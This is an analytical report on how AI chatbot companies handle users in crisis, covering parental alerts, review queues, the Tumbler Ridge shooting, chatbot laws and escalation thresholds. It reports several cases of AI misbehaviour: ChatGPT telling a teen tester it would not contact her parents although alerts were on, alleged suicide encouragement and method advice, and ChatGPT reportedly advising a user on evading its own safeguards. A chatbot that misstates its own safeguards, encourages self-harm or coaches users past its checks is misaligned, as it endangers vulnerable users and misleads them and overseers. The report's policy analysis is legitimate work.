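The institute replied that some of its accounts had passed the three-hour mark, but it did not say how many. If 13 accounts were eligible and none produced an alert, the true alert rate for such conversations is unlikely to exceed about 21%. If only five were eligible, it could be as high as 45%. Either rate would be poor for teenagers who openly disclosed a crisis. The waiting period is also a weakness, because a parent may link the accounts in response to something alarming that happened that evening.

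The institute concluded that alerts depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is, because only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations had produced any. That is plausible, but those accounts had also long passed the three-hour mark. Testers can also see only whether an email arrives. When none does, the software may have missed the conversation or a reviewer may have dismissed it, perhaps after recognising a test, and more reviewers would not help in either case.

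Testers could separate these explanations in a further test by linking every account a day in advance and varying the accounts' histories. A test of 29 accounts could be large enough. If all of them produced an alert within an hour, testers could be 95% confident that at least nine in ten similar conversations would do so.

In November 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also reported that ChatGPT failed to notify parents in almost all of the crises the group simulated. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026), which gets the group's name slightly wrong, doesn't say how many accounts the group used or how long they had been linked. The group is not a neutral tester, since it says its earlier research is helping Oregon's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Youth AI Safety Institute, by contrast, takes money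 from technology companies, including some whose products it assesses, and says they have no control over its results.

### What a faster alert would gain

AI mental health apps designed for teenagers responded much faster. When the institute's testers made similar disclosures to these apps, a parent or guardian got a phone call within 15 minutes.

On the same assumptions as before, the Houston survivors' intervals give a rough idea of how much faster alerts would help if a parent acts immediately. An alert after 24 hours would have come before the attempt in 13% of cases, one after three hours in about 26%, and one after one hour in 29%. A phone call after 15 minutes would have come before the attempt in about 60%. By this estimate, cutting the delay from three hours to OpenAI's one-hour target would save few people, but cutting it from one hour to 15 minutes could save many more. A phone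 call is also harder to miss than an email.

Until an alert arrives, the teenager has only the chatbot's replies. The institute gave ChatGPT the same 201 crisis prompts before and after teen mode launched. On prompts about suicide and self-harm, the share of replies that named a crisis hotline fell from 88% to 77%. Across all 201 prompts, the share of replies that asked a question, often about the user's safety, fell from nearly all to 13%. With fewer questions asked, a reviewer would also have fewer answers from the user about the immediate danger. An update to the underlying model, rather than teen mode, may have caused the changes.

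However, the share of replies that encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult rose from 87% to 94%. When no alert goes out, this advice may be the fastest way to reach a parent. But ChatGPT also told a tester posing as a 16-year-old that it would not contact her parents, although their account was linked and alerts were on. A teenager who believes this may speak more freely but would have no reason to expect help.

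### Cases that reach the courts

Individual cases become public mostly after a death or an arrest. If a relative reads a notice and stays with the person overnight, nobody sues, and nobody can prove that there would otherwise have been an attempt. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, counts at least a dozen lawsuits that accuse ChatGPT of feeding users' delusions or contributing to self-harm or suicide. That count is weak evidence of how often review fails, because it leaves out the successes. Each side in a lawsuit also chooses which messages to quote.

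According to Hembree, Adam Raine's parents allege that ChatGPT repeatedly gave their son specific advice on suicide, and they blame OpenAI's deliberate design choices. OpenAI has denied in court that it caused his death. If the allegation is true, a better automated reply would have been the most direct safeguard, because the harmful answers arrived in seconds and a reviewer could have stopped them only by holding every message.

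The alleged advice came on numerous occasions, and if these were spread over several days, even a slow review after the first could have led to an alert in time for his parents to act. But OpenAI introduced parental alerts only after his death, and without some way to tell his family, faster review would have made little difference.

### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot and killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the secondary school, and then killed herself. OpenAI's staff had reviewed her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

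O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, gave the company's version of events in a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. Software detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who considered whether it broke the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not refer the case to the police, because the staff had found no "credible and imminent planning" in what they could see.

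About a dozen OpenAI employees debated what to do, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarised by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, says that some of them wanted to contact the police and that the leadership decided against it. The post also gives OpenAI's reason for caution, that frequent referrals could distress young people when officers turn up unannounced.

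At least 225 days passed between the ban and the shooting. A week-long review would have used about 3% of that time, so a faster one would have changed nothing. The rule for when to refer a user to police mattered far more. Planned violence usually leaves time to act, but requiring an imminent threat rules out a referral for most of that time. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the attack, since that depended on what the police found and could legally do.

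OpenAI has since loosened the rule. O'Leary wrote that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral, and that OpenAI would report the same account if it were discovered today. According to the letter, the work on these criteria dates to "several months ago". If the new rule was already in force before February, OpenAI could have applied it to recently banned accounts and, by O'Leary's description, would then have referred this one to the police before the shooting. A company could reassess its old cases whenever its rules change.

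The ban also ended the conversations that staff could have watched. The shooter opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after her name became public, despite having a system to catch people who return after a ban. CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, says that she used various accounts after the ban. If those contained new warning signs, an alert from one of them could have given reviewers a second chance to decide, possibly much closer to the attack. O'Leary promised better detection of returning users and a direct line to the Canadian police, which would shorten the last step of a referral.

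British Columbia and the local school board sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in California in September 2026. They allege that the company identified the danger and chose not to warn the police. No court has yet applied a duty to warn to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). In November, OpenAI asked a judge to dismiss the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, arguing that conversations with AI deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*).

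Without the conversations, it is harder to judge whether a better automated reply could have helped. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI refused to give them to the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The company is also challenging an order for documents from the province's privacy commissioner (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*), but it has lost an attempt to keep the chat logs secret (Global News, *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*). Global News also cites a magazine report that ChatGPT advised the shooter on getting around its own safeguards. If the logs confirm that, the case against OpenAI would rest on the chatbot's replies as well as on what its staff decided in June.

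### Threats that Anthropic reported

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also has staff who review conversations and can report them to the police. In autumn 2026 they flagged a Florida woman who had allegedly threatened to shoot up a sheriff's office and later mentioned getting a new gun, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). Constantin's *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (2026) reports that deputies arrested her at home. The story comes from an arrest report, and Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not confirmed it.

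No attack took place, but that doesn't show whether the review was fast enough or unnecessary. The delay before the reviewers' report is unknown. If they acted on the threat alone, the delay depended mainly on how long their queue was. If they waited until she mentioned the gun, it depended on when she wrote again, and hiring more staff would not have shortened it.

In another case, Anthropic gave the FBI the messages and personal data of a man in South Korea who had threatened the company's headquarters. Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police* reports that the police who visited him found no dangerous materials. The warning had to pass through authorities in two countries before police reached him, which would be far too slow for a user half an hour away from a suicide attempt.

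Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, counts two voluntary reports to police within six weeks and notes that Anthropic has published no threshold for making them. Without a published threshold, an outsider who learned that a report took two days could not tell whether staff were slow to read the conversation or read it at once and waited for stronger evidence.

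## What to automate, what needs a live person and what can wait

A chatbot company can show a crisis line's number within seconds of a message, and it can usually leave a decision about banning an account until the next morning. Telling a relative or sending the police is harder to categorize, because it may be urgent and nobody can undo it.

### A rule for each action

The first step is to compare the action's intervention window with the latency the company achieves on a busy night, including the time the action takes to reach the user. If a person can comfortably decide within the window, a person should, since waiting does little harm and prevents mistakes. If not, the choice depends on how much harm a mistaken action does and whether anyone can reverse it. Software can act alone when its mistakes are minor or easy to undo. When they are serious and permanent, the company needs either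 a person on duty with almost no queue or the user's agreement in advance.

Suppose *p* is the share of flags that are true emergencies, *B* the benefit of acting in time, *H* the harm of acting wrongly, and *G* the share of true emergencies whose window closes during the wait for review. Acting before the review is better if

*p* × *B* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

The left side is the benefit lost by waiting, and the right side is the harm that a review would have prevented. This assumes that reviewers recognise every emergency and every false alarm, which overstates their accuracy. If one flag in five is right and half the windows for action close during the wait, the benefit of a timely action has to be more than eight times the harm of a wrong one to justify automation. Showing a crisis number easily passes that test, because it does little harm if the person was only quoting a song, but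 sending police to their door may not.

| Action | When it has to happen | If it is a mistake | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous information | Before the user can read it | A nurse or novelist has to rephrase the question | Software |
| Asking directly about risk | Within seconds | The user answers an awkward question | Software |
| Offering a crisis line | Within seconds | The user ignores it | Software |
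| Live handover | Within about two minutes of the user accepting | A counsellor loses some time, and the user can leave | Software makes the offer, and the user decides |
| Notifying a relative | Within minutes or hours | The relative can't unlearn it, and the user may be less safe at home | A person, with these cases first in the queue |
| Calling emergency services | Within minutes if the user is already hurt | Strangers arrive at the door, and a crew is unavailable to someone else | A person on duty, while software urges the user to call |
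| Banning an account | Within days | The user loses access until the company restores it | A person |
| Auditing past cases | Within weeks | The auditor corrects the finding | A person |

Refusal has to be automatic because a reviewer can't take back an answer once it has been sent. In *Making Chatbots Safe For Suicidal Patients*, Frances (2025) interviews the clinical psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who says that reducing access to a person's preferred method is one of the most effective ways to prevent suicide. Whiteside wants chatbots to block that access every time.

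A ban does little for someone in a suicidal crisis, and it did not keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter off ChatGPT. If a user is planning violence, the chatbot can immediately refuse to help. Staff then have time to decide on a ban and a police referral together.

Audits can wait only if the records still exist. Adam's Law, a California law on children and chatbots signed in September 2026, requires companies to keep the relevant conversations for at least three years after they notify a parent of a crisis or learn that a child has seriously self-harmed (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). This requirement takes effect in July 2027.

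### Putting a person into the conversation

Some people think a human should take over as soon as a user mentions suicide. Their best argument is that the chatbot may make things worse if nobody does. *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists 18 cases in which a chatbot allegedly contributed to self-harm, suicide or violence. In one, a 23-year-old Texan talked to ChatGPT for four hours before his death while it allegedly encouraged him. The reviewer in the invented case made a decision after 37 minutes. If the danger to the Texan was clear early on, a counsellor who joined after 37 minutes would still have had more than three hours with him.

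According to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* (2026), China proposed draft rules in December 2025 that required human operators to take over any conversation in which a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm. The operators also had to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact promptly.

The obvious objection is that it would take too many people. If the 1.8 million ChatGPT users a week with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each talked to a counsellor for 30 minutes, about 5,400 counsellors would be busy at any moment, 15 times as many as on 988. At 30 hours of conversation a week each, the company would need 30,000 counsellors. Supporters could reply that only the most urgent 2% need a person at once, which would keep 107 counsellors busy. Software would have to select that 2%, though, and it grades risk badly between the extremes.

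A stranger suddenly appearing in a conversation the user thought was private could also make things worse. Singer and Sheehan (2026) report this warning from the legal scholar Jeremy Daum in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*. It is plausible, though they cite no data for it.

Asking users before a counsellor takes over would remove most of the surprise. Users could decline an offer to talk to a named counsellor, and the company would learn how many do. It could also test different wordings of the offer by assigning them to users at random. An offer doesn't help someone who refuses all human contact, but a forced takeover might make that person close the app.

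China dropped the takeover requirement from its final rules. Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) describes this as one of several changes that made rigid requirements more flexible, which suggests regulators doubted that companies could comply. The draft never took effect, so the change is not evidence that takeovers fail. The final rules are also narrower, applying only to services that offer continuing emotional interaction and excluding question-answering and work assistants. They may therefore not cover a person who confides in a general-purpose chatbot.

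Under AB 1988, a bill California considered, a user's first credible statement of intent to harm themselves or others would have triggered a warning and a link to 988. A second such statement within 72 hours would have paused the chatbot until a human moderator had reviewed the statements in context and decided what to do. The bill's author argued that every minute matters and that the pause would direct people to trained professionals.

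The pause would have lasted as long as the queue, which reached four hours after a single day in the earlier example of an understaffed team. LegiList's *AB 1988* describes another version with a fixed pause of 20 minutes. That is better, but 48% of the Houston survivors made their attempt within 20 minutes of deciding. During those minutes, silence and a phone number are much safer than a chatbot that is encouraging the user to die. But if the chatbot is asking good questions and urging the user to call a friend, the pause removes the only company the user has. Users would also have learned from the first warning that another honest statement would end the conversation, and some would have learned to avoid making one. *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists the bill as inactive.

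Live handover is still worth building as an option to offer users in the most urgent cases. The chatbot should keep replying until the counsellor writes, and the counsellor should see a summary of the conversation only if the user agrees. If no counsellor joins within two minutes, the chatbot could offer a phone call, because 988 answers calls in about half a minute on average, even in months when it takes 12 minutes to answer texts. Whiteside proposes that chatbot companies help pay for 988 so that it has people ready to take direct handovers. Without that money, handovers from one company could add a fifth to 988's workload and make everyone else wait longer.

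### Leaving it to the chatbot

The opposite view is that the chatbot should respond, refer the user to a crisis line and leave the rest to the user. This response reaches every user the software recognises as being in crisis, at any hour, and nobody else has to read the conversation. Adults also keep the right to decide whom they talk to.

American lawmakers have mostly chosen this model. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including a notice that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. New York's law took effect two months earlier, and FPF's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes its safety provisions as similar. According to *Chatbot laws coming to a state near you* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), 11 states had passed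 chatbot laws by June 2026 and Hawaii's was awaiting signature. All 12 include controls for expressions of self-harm. Hawaii's governor has since signed.

The laws differ in what the software must detect. Hanson explains in *Mandating "Evidence-Based" Suicide Detection in Chatbots* that several require "evidence-based methods" of detection, although nobody has validated a scalable and highly accurate way to predict suicidal intent outside clinical settings. Metaverse Law's *AI Companion Chatbot Regulations* (2026) reports that Connecticut's law, in force since October, requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts. A company can probably comply with most of these laws without employing any human reviewers.

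A referral does little to help someone who chose a chatbot because they didn't want to call anyone. Whiteside says suicidal people share scripts online that instruct a chatbot to act as their therapist and never refer them to professionals. Software also misses hints. In a test Hanson describes, a user wrote that they had been wondering about death lately, and the chatbot responded as if this were a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources.

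A better reply can partly answer the first objection. The chatbot can ask whether the user is in danger now, help them write to a friend, and suggest a way to get through the next ten minutes. Whiteside recommends cold water or paced breathing to calm the body, followed by contact with another person. But a chatbot that has misread the danger will do none of this, and if no person reads any of the conversations, the company may not find out. Responding and referring is the right policy for the first minute, but it is too little for someone who stays in danger for hours, when a person would have time to help.

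### Approval before anyone else is told

A notice to a relative discloses something the user may have told no one else. If the software misclassifies a short story as a confession, an apology won't restore the user's privacy. A correct alert to a teenager's parent can be more dangerous than a false one if the parent is violent or is the cause of the teenager's despair. These risks are good reasons to have a person approve every notice to outsiders, as OpenAI does for its trusted contacts.

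Under Adam's Law, a company that determines there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct connection to 988 or an equivalent helpline; either is enough. The duty to notify applies only if the notice would not risk serious harm to the child. A reviewer can check the transcript for signs of abuse. Software might do that too, but no test described so far measured how well. If the home looks unsafe, the company can provide the helpline connection in seconds without notifying the parents.

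China's final rules have no such exception. They require companies to collect necessary information, such as the user's age and a guardian or emergency contact, and to contact that person promptly when the user clearly expresses an intention to die. Reviewers then know whom to call, but every provider ends up with a list of these contacts.

Police visits carry further risks. Whiteside belongs to a coalition of clinicians, researchers and people with experience of suicidal thoughts that has written to chatbot companies, asking them to avoid "carceral responses", meaning the use of police or confinement in a crisis. Someone who expected comfort may be frightened or humiliated when officers arrive, usually armed in the United States, and may never mention suicide again. The interview gives no rate for these harms, so it can't be used to compare them with the deaths that visits prevent. The one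 police visit in the Sona study could have been a needless intrusion or a rescue.

A company or crisis line could produce better evidence by recording, for each referral, whether police found the person, whether anyone was hurt or detained, and whether the person later sought help again. Until someone does, a reviewer should first try to reach the user, and should ask for an ambulance or a mobile crisis team where one is available. Sending police is easier to justify when someone else is in danger, or when the user is already hurt and nobody else can get there.

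Human approval adds delay, and the people who approve notices can be wrong. In the invented case, approval moves the sister's call from 16 minutes after the message to 54. A News Arena India article discusses extending to AI companies the duty to warn potential victims that American courts have placed on some therapists. It notes that moderators are not clinicians, and that asking them to judge who is a genuine threat could produce many false positives. False negatives are also possible, as Tumbler Ridge showed. Approval decisions are therefore only as good as the training and rules behind them. The delay is easier to fix, by putting these cases at the front of the queue.

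### Not monitoring at all

Privacy advocates can also argue that companies should not scan conversations for suicide risk at all. In a given week, more than 99.8% of ChatGPT's users show no explicit sign of suicidal planning, yet the software has to examine all of their conversations to find the users who do. The same system could later be used to look for dissent. People also tell a chatbot things they would tell no one else because no one else is there. Whiteside says many people are afraid to admit suicidal thoughts because they fear judgement, different treatment or losing control of their choices. If they learn that a stranger may read the chat and contact their family, those with the most to disclose may stop confiding in the chatbot.

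CCIA (2026), a technology trade association, makes a milder version of this argument. It opposed AB 1988 unless amended, partly because human review could expose users who discuss sensitive topics and because the bill's definition could cover speech unrelated to a crisis. The privacy risk is real, although CCIA's members also had a financial reason to object, since they would have had to pay for the reviewers. Hanson adds that under health-privacy laws such as Washington's, a software-generated inference about someone's mental state can itself count as protected health data.

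This objection applies more to people reading and storing conversations than to detection. The chatbot already has to process each message to answer it. If a classifier only changes the reply or displays a crisis number, and the company then deletes the score, no other person learns anything. That is a reasonable minimum even for users who refuse human review. Deleting everything would leave auditors with nothing to check, but a company can ask for volunteers, as Ash's makers did.

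Whether human review is worth its effect on honesty depends on how many people it discourages from speaking openly and how much it adds to the chatbot's own reply. Suppose 1,000 people would tell a chatbot they intend to die, its reply alone would prevent 50 attempts, and human review would prevent another 20. If announcing the review makes a share *x* of them keep quiet, the company prevents 70 × (1 − *x*) attempts instead of 50. Review does more good than harm as long as fewer than about 29% go silent. That limit falls as the chatbot's own replies improve. If the reply alone prevented 100 attempts and review still added 20, the limit would be about 17%.

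These numbers are invented, and none of the studies described so far measured the real ones. The closest evidence is from the Quebec platform, whose users were far more willing to answer questions about suicidal thoughts than to give even an alias. That favours telling users plainly who may read their messages and letting adults decline to have anyone contacted. Monitoring users secretly would keep them from going silent only until the news reported it.

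### Do any of these laws set a deadline?

| Rule | Required response to a suicidal user | Required role for a person | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's draft, December 2025 | Takeover, and contact with a guardian or emergency contact | Takes over the conversation | "Promptly" for the contact |
| China's final rules, in force since 15 July 2026 | Intervention, and contact with a guardian or emergency contact | None specified | "Promptly" |
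| California's SB 243, in force since January 2026 | Referral to a crisis service | None specified | None stated |
| California's Adam's Law, from July 2027 | Referral, plus a parental notice or a direct helpline connection for a child in imminent danger | None specified | "Timely" referral, and notice "as soon as practicable" |
| California's AB 1988, inactive | Link to 988, then a pause after a second statement | Reviews before the chatbot resumes | Immediate pause, no limit for the review |

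None of these rules sets a limit in minutes or hours for a human review or a notice. Hanson's comparison of the state laws mentions no such limit either, and finds that none of them sets a threshold for ending a conversation. China's final rules require companies to set time limits for answering complaints, so a user who complains about a bill may have a clearer deadline for a response than a user who is about to attempt suicide.

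Canada may add another law, Bill C-34, which was introduced in June 2026 and would require crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence (The Canadian Press, *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’ but safety advocates say more work*, 2026). An advocate quoted in that article says the bill's effectiveness depends on how the details are worked out. In September, Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but The Canadian Press could not tell whether he meant this bill (*Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

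California nearly set a 12-hour deadline. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026) describes the June version of Adam's Law, which would have required a notice to a linked parent within that time for any substantial risk of a long list of harms. Twelve hours is often soon enough for the financial harms on the list, but it is far too slow for a suicidal crisis. On the earlier assumptions, a notice after 12 hours would have come before the attempt for only 13% of the Houston survivors.

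The enacted wording is stricter for a company that could send the notice in ten minutes, because the company could now be challenged for taking 11 hours. It is also harder to enforce, because a family may have to prove in court what was practicable on a particular night, and only after a child has been harmed. Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children* confirms that families will be able to sue over failures of parental notice. In China, regulators can suspend a service, but the fines would not cover the cost of a team of night-shift reviewers. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the maximum fine at about US$30,000, even when a violation has harmed someone's life or health.

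Lawmakers could require companies to publish their response times before setting a limit. California companies must report on their crisis protocols every year from July 2027. It would be a small change to add the median time from message to notice, the time for the slowest tenth and the number of flags nobody opened. These figures would also show whether a limit of, say, 15 minutes was realistic. A limit set too early might lead companies to flag fewer cases so that they could review the rest on time.

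### Sending an alert when no reviewer is free

The hardest case for the allocation rule is a notice to a relative when the queue is long. The notice is urgent, a mistake can't be undone, and the person who should check it may not get to it for hours.

The table below uses the Houston intervals to show what is at stake. It again counts time from the decision and, as in the invented case, allows eight minutes for the review and 16 for the relative to respond. It also assumes that one flag in five is right and that reviewers would stop every false notice.

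| Wait for a reviewer | Relative responds before the attempt, after review | The same, if software sends the notice at once | False notices for each extra timely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 58% | About 50 |
| 30 minutes | 32% | 58% | About 15 |
| 4 hours | 23% | 58% | About 11 |

Skipping the review when there is no queue gains little and sends many false notices. The tradeoff looks better when the queue is long, but a timely response won't always prevent an attempt. If it did so one time in ten, then with a 30-minute wait the company would send about 150 false notices for each attempt prevented. Some would reach the relatives of people who were miserable but in no immediate danger, and a call might still be welcome. Others would expose a private conversation with no benefit, and lead users to remove their contacts before they needed them.

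A timed release is a better answer than either extreme. The notice goes out after ten minutes unless a reviewer has opened the case, much as an English ambulance call returns to the dispatch queue when a clinician takes too long. With a four-hour review queue, the relative would respond before the attempt in almost half the cases under this rule, compared with 23% if the notice waited for review. At the earlier example's 60 flags an hour, sixteen reviewers would leave only 0.7% of flags unopened after ten minutes, but thirteen would leave 31%. An understaffed team could therefore rely on timed release instead of review, so the company should have to report how often notices go out this way.

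Timed release can fail dangerously because a queue may be long either when many people are in distress or when a faulty update has flagged thousands of harmless chats. In a four-hour queue, the ten-minute rule sends 15 false notices for each extra timely response when one flag in five is right, but it would send about 190 if only one in 50 were right. When the number of flags jumps suddenly, the company should suspend timed release while a few reviewers read a random sample. This delays notices by some minutes during a real surge, but it prevents a software error from alarming thousands of families.

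When adults name a contact, the company could ask whether it may notify that person if nobody can review the case within ten minutes. Users could change their answer later. A false notice could still do harm, but the user will at least have weighed that risk on a calmer day. Children can't make this choice in the same way, and the software may not know whether it is safe to tell a parent. For children, the company should offer the direct helpline connection immediately and put the parental notice at the front of the review queue.

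Calls to the police or an ambulance should not be released on a timer. The dispatcher would ask where the user is, whether they are hurt and whether anyone is with them, and software with only a transcript and an IP address often could not answer.

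## How to set the threshold for escalation

The estimates for timed release assumed that one flag in five is a true emergency. A company can change that share by moving its *escalation threshold*, the risk score or sign that leads it to escalate a conversation. A lower threshold catches more emergencies but produces more false alarms. When reviewers are busy, the extra flags can lengthen the queue so much that reviewers reach fewer emergencies in time. The usual way to choose a threshold leaves out this delay and weighs only the harm of a missed emergency against the harm of a false alarm.

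### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Suppose a conversation has a probability *p* of being a true emergency. Let a false alarm cost one unit of harm and a miss cost *R* units (*R* no longer stands for the offered load). Escalating costs 1 − *p* on average, because it does harm only if there is no emergency. Not escalating costs *p* × *R*. Escalating is therefore better if *p* × *R* > 1 − *p*, or

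*p* > 1 / (1 + *R*)

The threshold is 17% if a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, and 1% if it is 100 times as bad.

Cerebral, a telehealth company, used a program to search patients' messages for crises. To set its threshold, Swaminathan and colleagues asked six clinicians, business leaders and data scientists how many harmless messages they would be willing to read to avoid missing one real crisis. The group discussed the answers and settled on 20, which gives a threshold of 1/21, or 4.8%.

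Most people can answer a question about reading messages more easily than one about units of harm. But the question about messages counts only a specialist's wasted minutes as the harm from a false alarm, and the group apparently included no patients. Someone whose sister had received a mistaken alert would probably give a lower ratio.

A ratio of 20 means 20 false alarms for every real crisis only among the flags that just pass the threshold. Many true crises score much higher, so the average flag is more reliable. About two thirds of Cerebral's alerts were correct.

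### When a score of 5% doesn't mean 5%

The rule needs a true probability, and a classifier's score may not be one. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the messages it scores at 10% turn out to be crises. Cerebral's training data made good calibration unlikely. Because crises are rare, the researchers added messages from patients with a recorded crisis. Crises made up 32% of the training set but only 5.4% of the messages that passed the word search in live use.

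The odds that a random message was a crisis (the chance that it was divided by the chance that it wasn't) were 0.47 in the training set and 0.057 among the live messages that passed the word search, about an eighth as high. If a message had a 50% chance of being a crisis in the training set, a message with the same wording would therefore have only an 11% chance in live use.

Swaminathan and colleagues measured a smaller error, but the true odds were still only about a quarter of what the scores implied. A score of 4.8% would mean a risk of little more than 1%. A company with a cut-off of 4.8% would in effect treat a miss as roughly 80 times worse than a false alarm, although its staff had agreed on 20 times. To apply the agreed ratio, it would need a cut-off of about 17%. The researchers judged from a plot that scores below 10% were about right, but the difference between 1% and 5% is hard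 to see on a plot. They accepted the error because it leads to more false alarms rather than more misses.

It isn't clear which cut-off the program used in live use. The researchers give 0.01 for both the old messages and live use, but they also report that half of the harmless messages in live use scored above 0.019. A cut-off of 0.01 would have flagged more than half of those messages, but the program flagged 3%. Either the live cut-off was much higher, or the scores came from a different version of the program.

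Even if a detector is perfectly calibrated, the base rate of emergencies determines how many of its flags are false. The table shows a detector that flags 90% of emergencies and 1% of harmless conversations.

| Base rate | True flags per 100,000 conversations | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,500 | 950 | 83% |
| 0.5% | 450 | 995 | 31% |
| 0.05% | 45 | about 1,000 | 4.3% |

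This detector might suit a psychiatric clinic, but nearly all its flags would be wrong on a general-purpose chatbot. In the last row, even the average flag falls below Cerebral's 4.8%, so the company would have to raise the cut-off or find a better detector.

### A lower threshold that reaches fewer people

A hypothetical service has 20 true emergencies an hour. Thirteen reviewers take flagged conversations in order of arrival and spend 12 minutes on each. They can help in an emergency only if they open the conversation within ten minutes. A strict threshold flags 16 of the emergencies and 20 harmless conversations an hour. A looser one flags 18 emergencies and 42 harmless conversations.

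The looser threshold adds 24 flags, two of which are true. That is 8.3%, well above the 4.8% needed to justify the looser threshold under Cerebral's ratio. Avoiding two misses prevents 40 units of harm, while the 22 additional false alarms add only 22.

Loosening the threshold also raises the offered load from 7.2 to 12, the load in the earlier queueing example, and the mean wait from 5 seconds to 8.5 minutes. With the strict threshold, reviewers open nearly all 16 emergencies in time. With the looser one, 31% of flags wait longer than ten minutes, and reviewers open only 12.5 of the 18 emergencies in time. The company detects two more emergencies an hour but reaches 3.5 fewer in time. Each additional flag adds about 21 minutes to the combined wait of everyone in the queue.

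| Arrangement | Mean wait | True emergencies opened within 10 minutes, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold, 13 reviewers | 5 seconds | 16.0 |
| Looser threshold, 13 reviewers | 8.5 minutes | 12.5 |
| Looser, with a fourteenth reviewer | 2.9 minutes | 16.4 |
| Looser, highest scores first | 1.5 minutes for the 36 highest, 19 minutes for the rest | 17.0 |
| Looser, with a two-minute first look | under 1 minute | about 17.8 |

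Hiring a fourteenth reviewer makes the looser threshold slightly better than the strict one. Changing the order in which reviewers open flags helps more and costs nothing. If they always start with the 36 flags that would have passed the strict threshold, they reach nearly all of the 16 emergencies in that group and about one of the other two.

The last row assumes that a reviewer spends two minutes checking each flag, closes half of the false alarms after that check, and spends 12 more minutes on every other case. In *When to Triage in Service Systems with Hidden Customer Class Identities?*, Sun, Argon and Ziya (2022) study when a preliminary check like this is worth the time it takes. In the example, the check adds two hours of work every hour, so reviewers have to close at least ten of the 42 false alarms early to break even. If they closed none, the load would rise to 14 and thirteen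 reviewers would never catch up. If they mistakenly closed one true emergency in ten, the advantage over the strict threshold would disappear.

The best threshold also depends on the deadline. Thirteen reviewers with an hour instead of ten minutes would reach 17.9 emergencies with the looser threshold, even if they reviewed conversations in order of arrival. The two thresholds do equally well at a deadline of about 22 minutes. A company could therefore reasonably use a looser threshold for planned violence than for a suicidal crisis.

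*Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for services that invite people to ask for help. In its example, 60% of the people who receive an invitation ask for help, and 10% of the others ask anyway. If the service invites the 40 of 100 people who most need help, it receives 30 requests. If it can handle 40 requests, it should invite 60 people. If it can handle only ten and picks them at random, it should invite 30, so that people with less need don't take places from those with more.

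Under their assumptions, when there are 40 places, inviting 60 people rather than 40 raises the total benefit by 24%. When there are ten places, inviting 30 rather than 40 raises it by little more than 1%. Crowding therefore matters much less in their example than in the crisis queue, mostly because their service turns people away at once and nobody gets worse while waiting. In a simulation based on sepsis warnings at eight New York hospitals, common thresholds produced up to 40% less benefit than the best one. Chan and colleagues also found that a less accurate model could do up to 22.8% better than a more accurate one when each used its best threshold, because only accuracy near that threshold affects who gets help.

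### Which flag to open next

Since changing the order helped so much, a company should decide how to rank flags before it sets a threshold. The classic way to rank them is the *c*-*μ* rule, which has the reviewer take the case with the highest *c* × *μ*. Here *c* is the harm that each minute of delay does to a user, and *μ* is the rate at which a reviewer can finish cases of that kind (one divided by the handling time).

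Say each minute of delay does 10 units of harm to user A, whose case takes a reviewer 30 minutes, and 4 units to user B, whose case takes five. If A goes first, B waits 30 minutes and suffers 120 units of harm. If B goes first, A waits five minutes and suffers 50. The reviewer should help B first, although A is in more danger.

The rule assumes that every minute does the same harm. In a suicidal crisis, the harm may come all at once, when the person acts. If A has only five minutes left, A has to go first, whatever the products are. Among cases of similar urgency, a review team could still take the short ones first to shorten the queue. *Scheduling with Service-Time Information* (2021) reports that dividing jobs into two priority classes by predicted length more than halved the queue at 95% utilisation, even when some predictions were wrong.

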